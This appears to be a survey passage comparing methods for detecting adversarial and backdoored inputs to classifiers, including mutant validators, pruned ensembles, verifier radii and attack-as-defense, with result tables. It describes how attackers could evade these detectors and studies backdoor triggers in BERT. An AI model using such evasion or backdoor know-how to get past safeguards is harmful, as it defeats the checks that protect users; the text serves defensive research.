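Wang and colleagues' algorithm reports a rejected input as adversarial "with error bounded by β", but the share of good inputs it rejects can be much higher than β. With β at 0.05, activation inverse rejected 26% of the normal CIFAR-10 images.

Both figures can be right, because β concerns only whether the label change rate exceeds the threshold. Many correctly labelled images do have a rate above 5.96%, and the test correctly detects this. The mistake is treating a high rate as proof of a wrong label. Running more mutants would measure each image's rate more precisely but leave most of these false alarms in place. To estimate the chance that a rejected input is bad, an engineer also needs to know how the rates of good and bad inputs are distributed and how common bad inputs are.

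The limits also assume that each mutant is drawn independently at random. A validator that reuses a stored set can approximate this by shuffling the set for each input, though it then measures the rate within that set. If it always runs the mutants in the same order, every easy rejection depends on the same first few dozen mutants, so an unlucky selection affects all of those rejections.

### The cost of making and running mutants

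The table shows how many mutants Wang and colleagues' validator needed on average for bad inputs, and how long it took to make each one.

| Operator | Mutants per bad input, MNIST | Seconds to make one, MNIST | Mutants per bad input, CIFAR-10 | Seconds to make one, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inverse | 74.1 | 6.2 | 86.1 | 16.1 |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 75.5 | 1.4 | 121.7 | 11.9 |
| Weight shuffling | 105.4 | 7.7 | 176.2 | 9.3 |
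| Neuron switch | 145.3 | 6.3 | 303.0 | 9.5 |

The CIFAR-10 average for activation inverse is well above the 50 mutants in the worked example because bad inputs vary. Those with rates near the threshold take hundreds of mutants and pull the average up. (A separate cost table in the same paper gives 69 mutants instead of 86, without explaining the difference.)

Running a mutant on one image takes 0.3 to 0.7 milliseconds, so nearly all the time goes into making mutants. Editing the weights is quick, but the validator must then check that each mutant reaches 90% of the original network's accuracy and discard any that fail. At 0.3 milliseconds per image, checking one mutant on 10,000 test images takes three seconds.

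Checking a typical bad CIFAR-10 image with activation inverse takes about 26 milliseconds with stored mutants, but would take about 23 minutes if the validator made new ones for every input. Making a set of 500 takes a little over two hours, but the engineer does it only once. In practice, the validator therefore has to use stored mutants, even though this gives an attacker a fixed set to target.

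Even with stored mutants, accepting an image takes at least 233 extra runs, or about 70 milliseconds for this small network. Splitting the work across several machines shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. The method would be impractical for a service that already spends heavily on running a large network, because it would multiply that bill by more than 200.

### Fewer and more varied copies

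Chen and colleagues argue that the validator has to run many mutants because they are so similar to the original network. The edits are small, so many mutants repeat the network's answer, right or wrong, and only a few differ. Chen and colleagues' method, graph-guided testing (GGT), replaces the mutants with heavily pruned copies, which have most of their connections removed.

A random graph determines which connections a copy keeps, so different graphs produce copies with different connections. In a network that slides filters across an image, the output of one filter is a channel. GGT divides the channels of each layer into 64 groups and draws a graph with 64 points, each linked to three others. If two points are linked, the copy keeps the weights between the corresponding groups in neighbouring layers. It sets all the other weights to zero, which removes 1 − 3/64, or 95.3%, of the connections.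 Chen and colleagues then retrain the copy to recover its accuracy.

Because these copies are retrained, they are not mutants in the sense used so far, but the validator still counts how many disagree with the original network and applies the same sequential test. Even with two links per point, which removes about 97% of the connections, the copies' accuracy fell by only 4.35 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.00 on SVHN.

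Chen and colleagues also varied the average number of links between two points in the graph. Graphs with short paths produced slightly more accurate copies and usually slightly better detection. The differences were small, with AUROC on CIFAR-10's natural mistakes ranging from 0.930 to 0.939.

The next table compares the two methods with a limit of 100 copies per input. The AUROC rows use activation inverse for the mutants and short-path graphs for the pruned copies.

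| | Mutants, CIFAR-10 | Pruned copies, CIFAR-10 | Mutants, SVHN | Pruned copies, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad inputs rejected | 74.7% | 93.6% | 44.8% | 94.5% |
| Copies run per bad input | 51.1 | 30.0 | 77.2 | 28.5 |
| High-confidence bad inputs rejected | 58.7% | 94.3% | 32.6% | 91.7% |
| AUROC, C&W | 0.917 | 0.973 | 0.892 | 0.995 |
| AUROC, natural mistakes | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.890 | 0.908 |

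A pruned copy needs only 5.22% of the full network's arithmetic. Running thirty of them takes about as much computation as 1.6 runs of the original, compared with 51 runs for the mutants. Even checking an image with all 100 copies takes only about as much as five full runs. However, the engineer has to train every copy beforehand. Chen and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the copies are trained once and then used to check every input.

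The largest gain from using pruned copies is on high-confidence bad inputs, where the original network gives the wrong label a score above 0.9. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to 20 copies, the mutants, which usually repeat the original's mistake, caught almost none of these images, while the pruned copies still caught 61.5% on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on SVHN. With δ at a tenth of the threshold and both error limits at 0.05, the sequential test needs at least 15 label changes to reject an input, whatever the threshold. If the test ran as published, at least 15 of the 20 pruned copies disagreed with the original network on each image they caught.

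The improvement is smaller for natural mistakes, with AUROC rising by less than 0.02 on both datasets. Retrained copies learn from the same images as the original, so a photograph that one of them misclassifies may well fool the others. An attacked image exploits the weights of one network, so the improvement against attacks depends on adversarial examples not transferring well to the pruned copies. These experiments did not include an attacker who also targeted the copies. Chen and colleagues suggest that using many models makes a detector harder to evade, but they did not test this with an adaptive attack.

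### What software testers have learned about mutants

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 study mutants for their original purpose, which is grading a set of test inputs. Their results can suggest better copies for a validator, but they don't show that those copies would work, because none of the papers covers attack detection.

Mutants made by the same operator can differ greatly. In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used each operator of DeepMutation++, the successor to DeepMutation, to make 20 mutants from one MNIST network. They then counted the training images that some of the 20 labelled correctly and others did not. The share was 0.28% for Gaussian fuzzing, 67% for weight shuffling, 79% for neuron switch and 99.97% for activation inverse. In one example, two activation-inverse mutants of the same network differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points.

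These mutants did not have to satisfy Wang and colleagues' requirements for low mutation rates and a minimum accuracy, so a validator's mutants should be much steadier. The figures do show how much those two requirements matter, particularly for activation inverse, the operator that detected the most attacks. They also suggest that the right number of mutants depends on the network. For networks that estimate steering angles or gaze direction, 100 mutants were often too few for a stable estimate of average performance.

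Kim and colleagues trace this variation to randomness in training and in the operators, so their tool makes more mutants until the average performance settles. They also suspect that abrupt edits, such as reversing the sign of a weight, produce mutants that fail on almost any test set, which makes them little help in telling a good test set from a poor one. They propose two gentler operators, called inhibitors, which multiply the chosen weights by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. This shrinks the weights without changing their sign. With λ at 0.2, the weights 0.5, −1 and 2 become 0.4, −0.8 and 1.6. A weight inhibitor picks weights throughout the network, while a neuron inhibitor picks neurons and shrinks their outgoing weights. A search then looks for the smallest λ that still makes a statistically clear difference to the network's accuracy on its training data.

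Mutants should be sensitive to the quality of the tests. Kim and colleagues compare mutation scores from a full test set and a weak one containing only inputs that the network labels with high confidence. Sensitivity is the difference between the two scores divided by the full set's score. On MNIST it was 100% for both inhibitors and 97% for Gaussian fuzzing, but only about 1% for activation inverse, whose mutants also failed on the high-confidence images. Producing an inhibitor mutant took 339 seconds on average, compared with 20,545 seconds for a tool that retrains its mutants.

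A sensitive mutant changes the labels of uncertain inputs and keeps the labels of confident ones. This would suit a validator that must raise few false alarms, and it might catch many natural mistakes. But it would probably worsen the problem with high-confidence attacks, because the mutant is least likely to change the labels of those inputs.

Mutants can also be redundant. In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) grouped mutants whose edits were in similar places and had similar weights, tested one from each group, and gave the others the same result. This cut testing time by 35% on average and changed the mutation score by about 2%. They also grouped similar neurons and mutated each group together, which cut testing time by 70% but inflated the score by 27%.

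*Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (Ghanbari and Tavakkol, 2025) groups mutants by how they behave. The method runs every mutant on a few images, usually one per class. It then uses a Fourier transform to turn each mutant's outputs into a list of frequencies, and groups mutants whose lists are similar. Across ten networks, this left 36% fewer mutants to test and cut the time by 28%, with an average error of 0.72% in the mutation score. Grouping mutants by their raw outputs made the error about 24 times larger.

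About a third of the mutants were redundant for grading a test set, but a validator could not simply discard them. A mutation score summarizes results over thousands of images, and two mutants can contribute equally to it yet label the one image being validated differently. Keeping one mutant from each group would also change the label change rate, because 50 similar mutants would have one vote instead of 50. The engineer would then have to remeasure the average rate for normal inputs and set a new threshold. This would save little, because the sequential test determines how many mutants to run, and a smaller set mainly reduces the work of preparing them.

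Ahmed and colleagues use machine learning to choose the edits. They trained their system, TensorMutation, on 19,161 pairs of original and retrained networks to predict how a network's weights would have turned out if its training had contained a particular fault, such as the wrong learning rate. The system represents the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and can edit a new network without retraining it.

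One study compared the mutants with 12 real faults by measuring how far the inputs that broke each mutant overlapped with those that broke the faulty network. On a scale from 0 to 1, TensorMutation's median overlap was 0.181, significantly better than DeepMutation++'s 0.058. But random weight changes of the same size as TensorMutation's scored 0.117, and that difference was not statistically significant. All the networks were small and fully connected, without the image filters that the detection studies rely on. A validator doesn't need realistic faults, so the comparison with random changes may be the more useful result for it. Choosing the right size of change may achieve much of what the learned edits do with less effort.

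## Whether wrong labels lie close to the decision boundary

The usual explanation for why mutants disagree more about bad inputs is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker looks for a small change that alters the label, so the attacked image ends up just past the boundary.
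2. Training pushes the boundary away from typical images, so correctly labelled images lie far from it.
3. A small change to the weights moves the boundary a little.
4. Mutants therefore relabel attacked images more often than correctly labelled ones.

The argument depends on how close a wrongly labelled input lies to the decision boundary. It doesn't cover natural mistakes, because nobody put those inputs near the boundary on purpose, and it gives no reason to expect a wrong label far from the boundary to be unstable.

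### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two labels, we can calculate an image's distance from the decision boundary exactly. The classifier's score is s = w · x + b, where w is the list of weights, x is the list of pixel values and b is a constant. The label is A if s is positive and B if it is negative. The distance from the boundary is |s| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w.

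To make a mutant, add to each weight an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If n is the list of draws, the mutant's score is

(w + n) · x + b = s + n · x

The extra term is a sum of independent normal draws, each multiplied by a pixel value. It is therefore normal as well, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖x‖. The label changes if this term outweighs s in the opposite direction, which has probability

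P(label change) = Φ(−|s| / (σ‖x‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With ‖x‖ = 10 and σ = 0.1, the denominator is 1, and the formula gives these results:

| Image | Score | True label | Chance that a mutant changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, correct | 0.1 | A | 46% |
| Borderline, wrong | 0.1 | B | 46% |
| Confident, correct | 3 | A | 0.13% |
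| Confident, wrong | 3 | B | 0.13% |

The formula does not include the true label, so an image that the network misclassifies changes label exactly as rarely as one it classifies correctly with the same confidence. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that mutants detected far fewer of the bad inputs with high scores.

The linear case also shows when an attack leaves an image closer to the boundary than it started. Suppose a clean image lies at distance d from the boundary and the attacker moves it a distance r straight across. The image ends up r − d beyond the boundary, which is less than d only if r is less than 2d. An attack that searches for the smallest r easily meets this condition, but one that takes a step of fixed length may not.

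### How real mutants differ

The four operators in the mutant study make large edits to a small part of the network rather than adding a little noise to every weight, so their effect on an image depends on how much its label relies on the edited part. Wang and colleagues also discard inaccurate mutants, a step the formula does not account for.

In the linear case, the label change rate cannot exceed 50%, which is the rate for an image exactly on the boundary. Activation inverse changed the labels of FGSM and JSMA images from MNIST slightly more than 50% of the time. Part of the excess may come from having ten labels, since an image near several boundaries can cross any of them.

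In a deep network, two images at the same distance from the decision boundary can have quite different label change rates. When small noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight, a first-order approximation gives a label change rate of about Φ(−m / (σg)), where m is the gap between the two highest logits and g is the length of that gap's gradient with respect to the weights. The distance to the boundary is about m / h, where h is the length of the gap's gradient with respect to the pixels, and g and h can vary separately. A small change to the weights moves the boundary a little on average, but it may move the boundary much more near some images than near others.

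### How far past the boundary attacks stop

Zhao and colleagues measured the distances with CLEVER, which samples gradients around an image to estimate the smallest change that would alter its label. They used both the first 100 test images from each dataset and attacked versions of those images. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does.

| Image | Distance score, MNIST | Distance score, CIFAR-10 |
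|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.5572 | 0.3851 |
| FGSM | 0.1093 | 0.2743 |
| BIM | 0.0256 | 0.0329 |
| JSMA | 0.0550 | 0.0128 |
| C&W | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

C&W images lie almost on the boundary. On MNIST, they scored 0.0004 for a change to the second-ranked label and 0.1384 for a change to the fifth. The second-ranked label is often the original one, so these images seem to have only just crossed the boundary.

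FGSM's single fixed step can overshoot the boundary. On CIFAR-10, FGSM images were only 1.4 times closer to the boundary than clean ones, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. On MNIST, the first study found FGSM images 33 times closer than clean ones, but *Attack as Detection*, a 2024 follow-up by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, found them only 2.2 times closer when it repeated the measurement with different attack settings.

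An attacker can also deliberately push an image farther past the boundary by raising κ, the margin by which the wrong label must win in C&W. When Zhao and colleagues raised κ from 0 to 8 on CIFAR-10, the distance score rose from about zero to 0.13, and the L2 length of the change grew from 0.41 to 0.99. Attacked images lie near the boundary because most attackers try to keep the change small, but an attacker who can make a larger change can avoid the boundary.

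### Measuring the distance with a verifier

Liu and colleagues skip the mutants and measure the distance itself, as the robustness radius in the L∞ norm:

R(f, x) = max { η : f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖∞ ≤ η }

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change up to a given size alters the label. It answers only for one size at a time, so Liu and colleagues find the radius by binary search:

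1. Start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 0.256.
2. Ask the verifier about the midpoint.
3. If it proves the label stable there, make the midpoint the new lower limit. Otherwise, make it the new upper limit.
4. Repeat until the limits are less than 0.001 apart, and report the lower one.

Searching for the radius takes eight or nine queries to a verifier. A complete verifier, which always gives the exact answer, took 11 seconds per query on a network of only about 100 neurons, or about a minute and a half per image. An incomplete verifier took less than a second, but it sometimes fails to prove that a stable label is stable, so it underestimates the radius. If the validator only has to compare the radius with a fixed threshold, one query is enough.

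Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds on 100 images of each kind, using the fast verifier and a larger MNIST network that was 98.62% accurate. This table gives the share of images that each of three thresholds rejected.

| Reject below | Correctly labelled | Natural mistakes | FGSM, step 0.1 | FGSM, step 0.05 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0% | 28% | 42% | 57% | 77% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
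| 0.016 | 24% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 0.010, the validator also rejected every image from HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's labels. So at a false alarm rate of 3%, it caught 75% of natural mistakes and 95% to 100% of attacks. A second, random sample gave similar figures, including a 4% false alarm rate, but 100 images per group is too few to estimate such a small rate precisely.

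Natural mistakes tend to lie near the boundary, but less reliably than attacked images do. Some apparent exceptions in any test set may not be mistakes. Zhao and colleagues examined MNIST images that the dataset itself labels wrongly. Measured from the network's own label, these images were about as far from the boundary as normal ones, with distance scores of 0.0070 and 0.0069 respectively. The network was probably right about many of them, but a tester who trusts the dataset would count accepting them as an error.

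The method did much worse on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues' main network there was only 73.66% accurate, and FGSM images were almost indistinguishable from correctly labelled ones. Averages over ten images of each kind, for three versions of the network with different activation functions, show how little separated them:

| Activation function | Correctly labelled | Natural mistakes | FGSM, step 0.1 | C&W |
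|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 | 0.0005 |
| Tanh | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |

Liu and colleagues blame the network's low accuracy, which they believe leaves large "holes" for attacks. The linear case suggests that the attack's step size also contributed. A step of 0.1 is about 60 times the average radius of a correctly labelled image on the ReLU network, so nothing made the attack stop near the boundary.

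But this can't be the full explanation, because the same step is also too long on MNIST. On one of the small MNIST networks, correctly labelled images had an average radius of 0.0227, so a linear boundary would leave an FGSM image almost 0.08 beyond it. The measured average was 0.0091. The fast verifier's caution doesn't explain the gap, since its nonzero figures on that network were at least 44% of the exact ones. The regions of wrong labels that FGSM reaches there are probably narrow or irregular, so even a long step lands near some boundary. That helps the validator, but it is a property of these particular networks that the argument doesn't guarantee.

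Speed also limits the method. The fast verifier took 1.7 seconds per question on the small ReLU network for CIFAR-10. According to Zhao and colleagues, the winner of a 2022 verification contest needed over 100 seconds on average to check one property of a four-layer network with 100,000 neurons. Verifiers also did not support the layers in the more accurate modern designs, so Liu and colleagues could not use those designs.

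Liu and colleagues worry that an attacker who knows about the check could aim for a large radius. They suggest also testing whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution, as the radii of correctly labelled images did on 25 of their 34 networks. They believe this test would be hard to evade, but they did not try an attack designed to evade it.

### Altering the image instead of the network

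nMutant, the 2018 detector by Wang and colleagues, counts label changes under random edits to the image, such as altered lighting or a covered rectangle. In the linear case, adding normal noise of size τ to every pixel changes the label with probability Φ(−d / τ), where d is the distance to the boundary. Noise on the image therefore measures distance directly, whereas noise on the weights also depends on how bright the image is, through ‖x‖.

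The 2018 paper explains its results by arguing that wrongly labelled points are rare everywhere, even around an attacked image, so a random change will usually land on a point with the correct label. If so, most random changes would relabel an attacked image. On MNIST, with the smallest changes, only 4.9% did so for FGSM images and 10.4% for C&W images, compared with 0.13% for normal ones. About 90% to 95% of the altered copies kept the wrong label, which fits an image near the edge of a fairly large wrongly labelled region better than one surrounded by correct labels. On CIFAR-10 the rates ranged from 54% for C&W to 69% for JSMA, so the explanation is more plausible there. But normal CIFAR-10 images were also unstable, with an average rate of up to 24%.

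On MNIST, nMutant caught 54% to 69% of natural mistakes, depending on the threshold, and accepted 96% to 98% of normal images. On CIFAR-10, it caught about 88% of natural mistakes but only 55% to 57% of C&W images. The CIFAR-10 figures are uncertain because the experiment probably used different settings from those in the paper. With the strictest settings in the paper, nMutant's sequential test would need at least 149 label changes to reject an image, but the reported averages are around 25.

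### Measuring how hard the image is to attack

A2D ("attack as defense") is based on the idea that an image near the boundary should be easy to push across it. The validator attacks each incoming image, counts the steps until the label changes, and rejects the image if the count is unusually low. In the linear case, each BIM step of size α moves the score towards zero by α times the sum of the absolute weights, so the count is proportional to |s|, rounded up to a whole step.

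Zhao and colleagues set the threshold from 1,000 clean images. In one version, the validator rejects any image whose step count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the clean average, which gives a false alarm rate of about 10%. They chose iterative attacks because FGSM always takes one step. To compare the method with mutants on CIFAR-10, they moved the threshold so that both methods accepted about 74% of clean images.

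| Method | Bad images rejected | Runs or steps per bad image | Runs or steps per clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 90.6% | 67 | 376 |
| BIM | 93.0% | 14 | 65 |
| JSMA | 92.6% | 6 | 33 |

Each step needs a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one. But in their 2024 follow-up, Zhao and colleagues found that a step took less time than a mutant run, because the mutation method had to load a new network for every run. On MNIST, loading took 3 milliseconds and prediction took 0.6. A single CLEVER estimate took much longer, at 450 seconds on MNIST and 1,150 on CIFAR-10. A2D also worked on the large images in ImageNet, where BIM needed one step for a typical attacked image and four for a clean one. The validator caught 95.2% of the attacks there and accepted 89.6% of clean images.

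FGSM images were again hard to detect on a weak CIFAR-10 network. Counting BIM steps gave an AUROC of 0.712 for these images on a network with 80.3% accuracy. On the more accurate network from the mutant study, it gave 0.899, compared with 0.862 for the mutants. Both ways of measuring distance fail on the same attack when the network is inaccurate, which suggests that the problem is the distances themselves rather than how they are measured.

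Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who knows about the defence, which the mutant study does not. Such an attacker could directly reward images that need many steps. They dismiss this as infeasible because a step count has no gradient and computing it requires running an attack inside the attack. That is weak protection, since attackers often replace such a quantity with a smooth approximation, a technique the paper mentions. They instead tested the C&W attack with κ between 0 and 20.

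On MNIST, A2D caught every attacked image up to κ = 15 but missed about 3% at κ = 20. Zhao and colleagues then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, and flagged any image it reproduced badly. The autoencoder caught every attacked image at κ = 20, where the changes were largest, so none got past both checks. On CIFAR-10, they combined A2D with an adversarially trained network and allowed changes of up to 1.6 in L2. Without A2D, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0 and on none from κ = 15 upwards. Adding A2D kept the success rate at or below 3% for every κ.

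These results show that evading one defence makes it harder to evade the other. A2D easily catches images near the boundary, but moving an image further away uses up the attacker's budget. Zhao and colleagues do not report the same test for A2D alone on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where the attacker has the most room. They measured a change of 0.99 at κ = 8, well inside the limit of 1.6. Raising κ also lengthens A2D's attack only indirectly, so an attacker who searches for images with a high step count might do better.

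### Backdoored inputs

Backdoors provide a contrasting test of the argument, because their wrong labels come from training rather than from a search for the nearest boundary. *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studied backdoors in BERT, a language model used there to classify texts such as film reviews. The triggers included lookalike characters, sentences containing three chosen words, and machine-written sentences.

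Mutating the model changes its predictions less for backdoored inputs than for clean ones. Wei and colleagues tested 100 clean and 100 backdoored reviews on 100 mutants made with the activation inverse operator. The probabilities moved much more for the clean reviews, and a simple threshold could separate the two groups. This agrees with what Jin and colleagues saw in images. Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured the distance to the boundary on MNIST. Backdoored images scored 0.0200 and normal ones 0.0098, so the wrongly labeled images were about twice as far from the boundary as the correctly labeled ones.

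Backdoor attacks are consistent with the link between an input's distance from the decision boundary and the stability of its label, but they contradict the idea that wrongly labelled inputs lie close to the boundary. Such inputs lie close when an attacker has minimised the change to the input or when the network was unsure, and neither is the case with a backdoor.

Researchers disagree about why the trigger is so stable. Jin and colleagues argue that one trigger has to work on every image, so it must push most of them well past the boundary. Wei and colleagues argue that a few neurons learn the trigger, so the label holds as long as a mutation misses them. Yet when Jin and colleagues used dropout on a small MNIST network, backdoored images were about as unstable as clean ones, which they attributed to the backdoor using only a few neurons.

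Both could be right, because the outcome depends on how many neurons the mutation affects. If a trigger relies on five neurons and a mutant alters 5% of all neurons at random, 77% of mutants leave all five unchanged. If dropout switches off half the neurons, only 3% of copies keep all five.

To build a detector, Wei and colleagues plant backdoors of their own in the suspect model, mutate the backdoored model, and train a second network to recognise how the mutations change its output probabilities for triggered texts. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. Across three collections of texts, the system caught between 89% and 100% of inputs with the three kinds of trigger, at false alarm rates of 2% to 18%. It was less reliable when the trigger was a writing style, and caught only 48% when the attacker had rewritten posts from a hate-speech collection in the style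 of song lyrics.

Before settling on the operators, they compared five on film reviews, using a planted backdoor of the same kind as the attacker's. One of the five, neuron effect block, cuts a neuron's connections to the next layer. These are the results at a mutation rate of 5%:

| Edit | Chosen words: caught | Chosen words: false alarms | Written sentences: caught | Written sentences: false alarms |
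|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | 26.4% | 2.2% | 89.7% | 1.2% |
| Weight shuffling | 71.1% | 1.4% | 89.9% | 3.3% |
| Neuron effect block | 59.6% | 1.1% | 96.5% | 0.7% |
| Activation inverse | 96.0% | 3.7% | 84.2% | 11.2% |
| Neuron switch | 56.6% | 2.4% | 96.3% | 2.8% |

Gaussian fuzzing exposed the written-sentence triggers far better than the chosen-word triggers, while activation inverse did the reverse. If every edit measured the same distance to the boundary, the same kind of trigger should stand out most under every edit. Part of the difference may come from the second network, which is trained separately for each edit. But the pattern also fits the view that a mutant tests how much a label depends on the particular neurons it changes, which distance from the boundary indicates only roughly.

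## When disagreement carries information

A mutant starts with the original network's weights and therefore most of its mistakes. Networks trained separately may make mistakes on different inputs, which would make their agreement better evidence that a label is right. How much better depends on how often they are wrong on the same input.

### Independent and shared errors

Two networks' errors are independent if learning that one has mislabelled an input does not change the chance that the other has too. They are correlated if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely.

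Suppose five networks choose between two labels, and each is wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly k of them are wrong is

C(5, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k networks out of five. The majority is wrong when three, four or five members are, which adds up to 0.81% + 0.045% + 0.001%, or about 0.86%. If all five make their mistakes on the same inputs, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and four of the networks add nothing. The agreement threshold matters only in the first case:

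| Members that must agree | Right answer | Wrong answer | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, independent errors | 99.14% | 0.86% | 0% |
| 4 of 5, independent errors | 91.85% | 0.05% | 8.10% |
| 5 of 5, independent errors | 59.05% | 0.001% | 40.95% |
| Any threshold, identical errors | 90% | 10% | 0% |

With more than two labels, wrong answers become rarer still under independence, because the mistaken members must also pick the same wrong label.

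Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of inputs fool all five networks, and on the rest the networks err independently, often enough to bring each one's overall error rate to 10%. The majority is then wrong on 5.1% of inputs. Adding more networks of the same kind or raising the threshold can't bring that below 5%, because the networks all agree on the wrong answer for the inputs that fool them all.

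A common way to measure the dependence is the correlation ρ between two members' errors. If the members are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then, in the form given by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two networks that each err 10% of the time, this gives 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. In the mixed example above, ρ is about 0.47. Researchers also use simpler counts, such as how often two members disagree or how often both are wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker showed in 2003 that none of these measures reliably predicts an ensemble's accuracy.

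A correlation measured on ordinary test images is also weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker picks the inputs and will look for ones that fool every model in the vote.

### Why one attack fools many networks

Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which makes that search easier. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019), in *n-ML*, give the accepted explanation that networks performing the same task have similar gradients, so a change that raises one network's loss tends to raise the others'. Attackers can improve their chances by attacking several substitute networks at once, or by requiring that the altered image still fool the networks after it is shifted or resized.

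Sharif and colleagues used both techniques to make examples aimed at a particular wrong label, then passed them to ordinary networks. The networks gave the attacker's chosen label 98.57% of the time on CIFAR-10, 43% on MNIST and 20% on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were all variants of one design, which probably helped the attacker.

When each member gives the attacker's label on 98.57% of attacked images, the vote fails even if the members' errors are independent. Five such networks would all give that label on 93% of the images, so even a rule requiring unanimity would accept those inputs. The attack has raised both the members' error rates and the correlation between their errors, and a defence has to reduce at least one of the two.

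Very different kinds of model can still be fooled by the same altered inputs. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) studied network intrusion detection, where a model labels each record of network traffic as normal or malicious. Alatawi altered malicious records with eight attacks aimed at one neural network, then tried them on fourteen other models, including decision trees, linear classifiers and another neural network. On average, these models labelled 56% of the altered records normal. (The paper's abstract gives 41%, but 56% fits its detailed results.) A hard vote among nine of the best models labelled 60% normal, a soft vote 55%, and a combination learned by a further model 52%.

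Voting gained almost nothing on average because it helped against some attacks and hurt against others. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool examples fooled the typical single model 82% to 88% of the time, and the ensembles did worse, passing 98% of the PGD examples and 95% of the FGSM ones. Examples from JSMA and the L∞ version of C&W transferred poorly, and the ensembles cut their success rates to 13% and 9%.

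A majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common. If an attack fools each of five members 85% of the time, independently, it fools the majority 97% of the time. Independence helps a majority vote only when the typical member is right more often than wrong. Independence is still useful to a validator that can reject inputs. In the same example, the attack fools all five members together only 44% of the time, and at least one member disagrees the other 56% of the time. Alatawi's ensembles always had to give an answer, so they could not use that disagreement.

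An ensemble also trained on altered records let through only 3% of such records in testing, but the test used the same eight attacks as the training. The attacks also changed the recorded traffic features, and a real attacker may not be able to send packets that produce every altered record.

In *AMDS*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) use disagreement among models as a signal of attack. They run six models of different kinds on each traffic record and measure how much the models' probabilities vary. They combine this variation with two other signals: how undecided the ensemble is overall, and how far the record is from ordinary traffic. The weights on the three signals add up to one, and a search picks the values that best separate clean records from attacked ones.

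For four attacks that follow or estimate gradients, disagreement received the largest weight, between 0.43 and 0.53. Its weight was 0.01 for the morphing attack, which shifts every feature by a small fixed amount. This may be because a uniform shift affects all six models the same way, leaving little disagreement to detect.

No signal worked well alone, with AUROCs from 0.138 to 0.549. For the combined score, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.943 on FGSM but a detection rate of only 2.4% at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms. Those three figures cannot all be right, so the combined results are hard to trust. The weights may therefore indicate which attacks cause disagreement, but they are weak evidence that the system catches them.

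### Training networks to disagree

If separate training leaves networks too alike, the training itself can push them apart. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, train five networks together with a loss that has two parts:

J = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ(y | x) + λ × the average over all pairs of members of pₙ(x̃) · pₘ(x̃)

The first part is the ordinary loss, which falls as the N members give the correct label y a higher probability on the clean image x. The second part is a penalty for agreement on x̃, a copy of the image with random noise added to every pixel. pₙ(x̃) is the list of probabilities from member n, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If two members both give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the dot product is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If one member reverses the two numbers, it falls to 0.18. λ sets the weight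 of disagreement relative to accuracy.

The penalty applies whether the members agree on a right or a wrong label. A little noise rarely changes what is in a picture, so the training penalizes many correct answers. Bagnall and colleagues accept this because they want members that behave alike on clean images and differently on all other inputs.

The ensemble decides whether to reject an image by rank vote. Each member ranks the labels from most to least likely, starting at 0. The validator adds up the ranks for each label and rejects the image if the lowest total is above a limit. On MNIST the limit is 2. If three members rank "7" first and two rank it second, its total is 2 and the image passes. If one of those two had ranked it third, the total would be 3, and the validator would reject the image unless another label had a total of 2 or less. An accepted image gets its label from a soft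 vote.

The rank vote uses more information than a count of first choices because it treats a member that ranks the winning label second as disagreeing less than one that ranks it ninth.

The validator rejected 0.9% of clean MNIST images and 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. With harmless random noise added, it rejected 30% and 39%. The accuracy figures imply that the ensemble had correctly labelled about two-thirds of the rejected noisy CIFAR-10 images and over 90% of the rejected noisy digits. The training method causes these unnecessary rejections, and a camera in poor light would trigger them constantly.

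The attacks in the next table had full access to the CIFAR-10 ensemble but targeted only its labels, not the validator. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, is the share of images that passed the validator with a wrong label.

| Attack | Detected | Labelled correctly, all images | Accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 81.6% | 15% |
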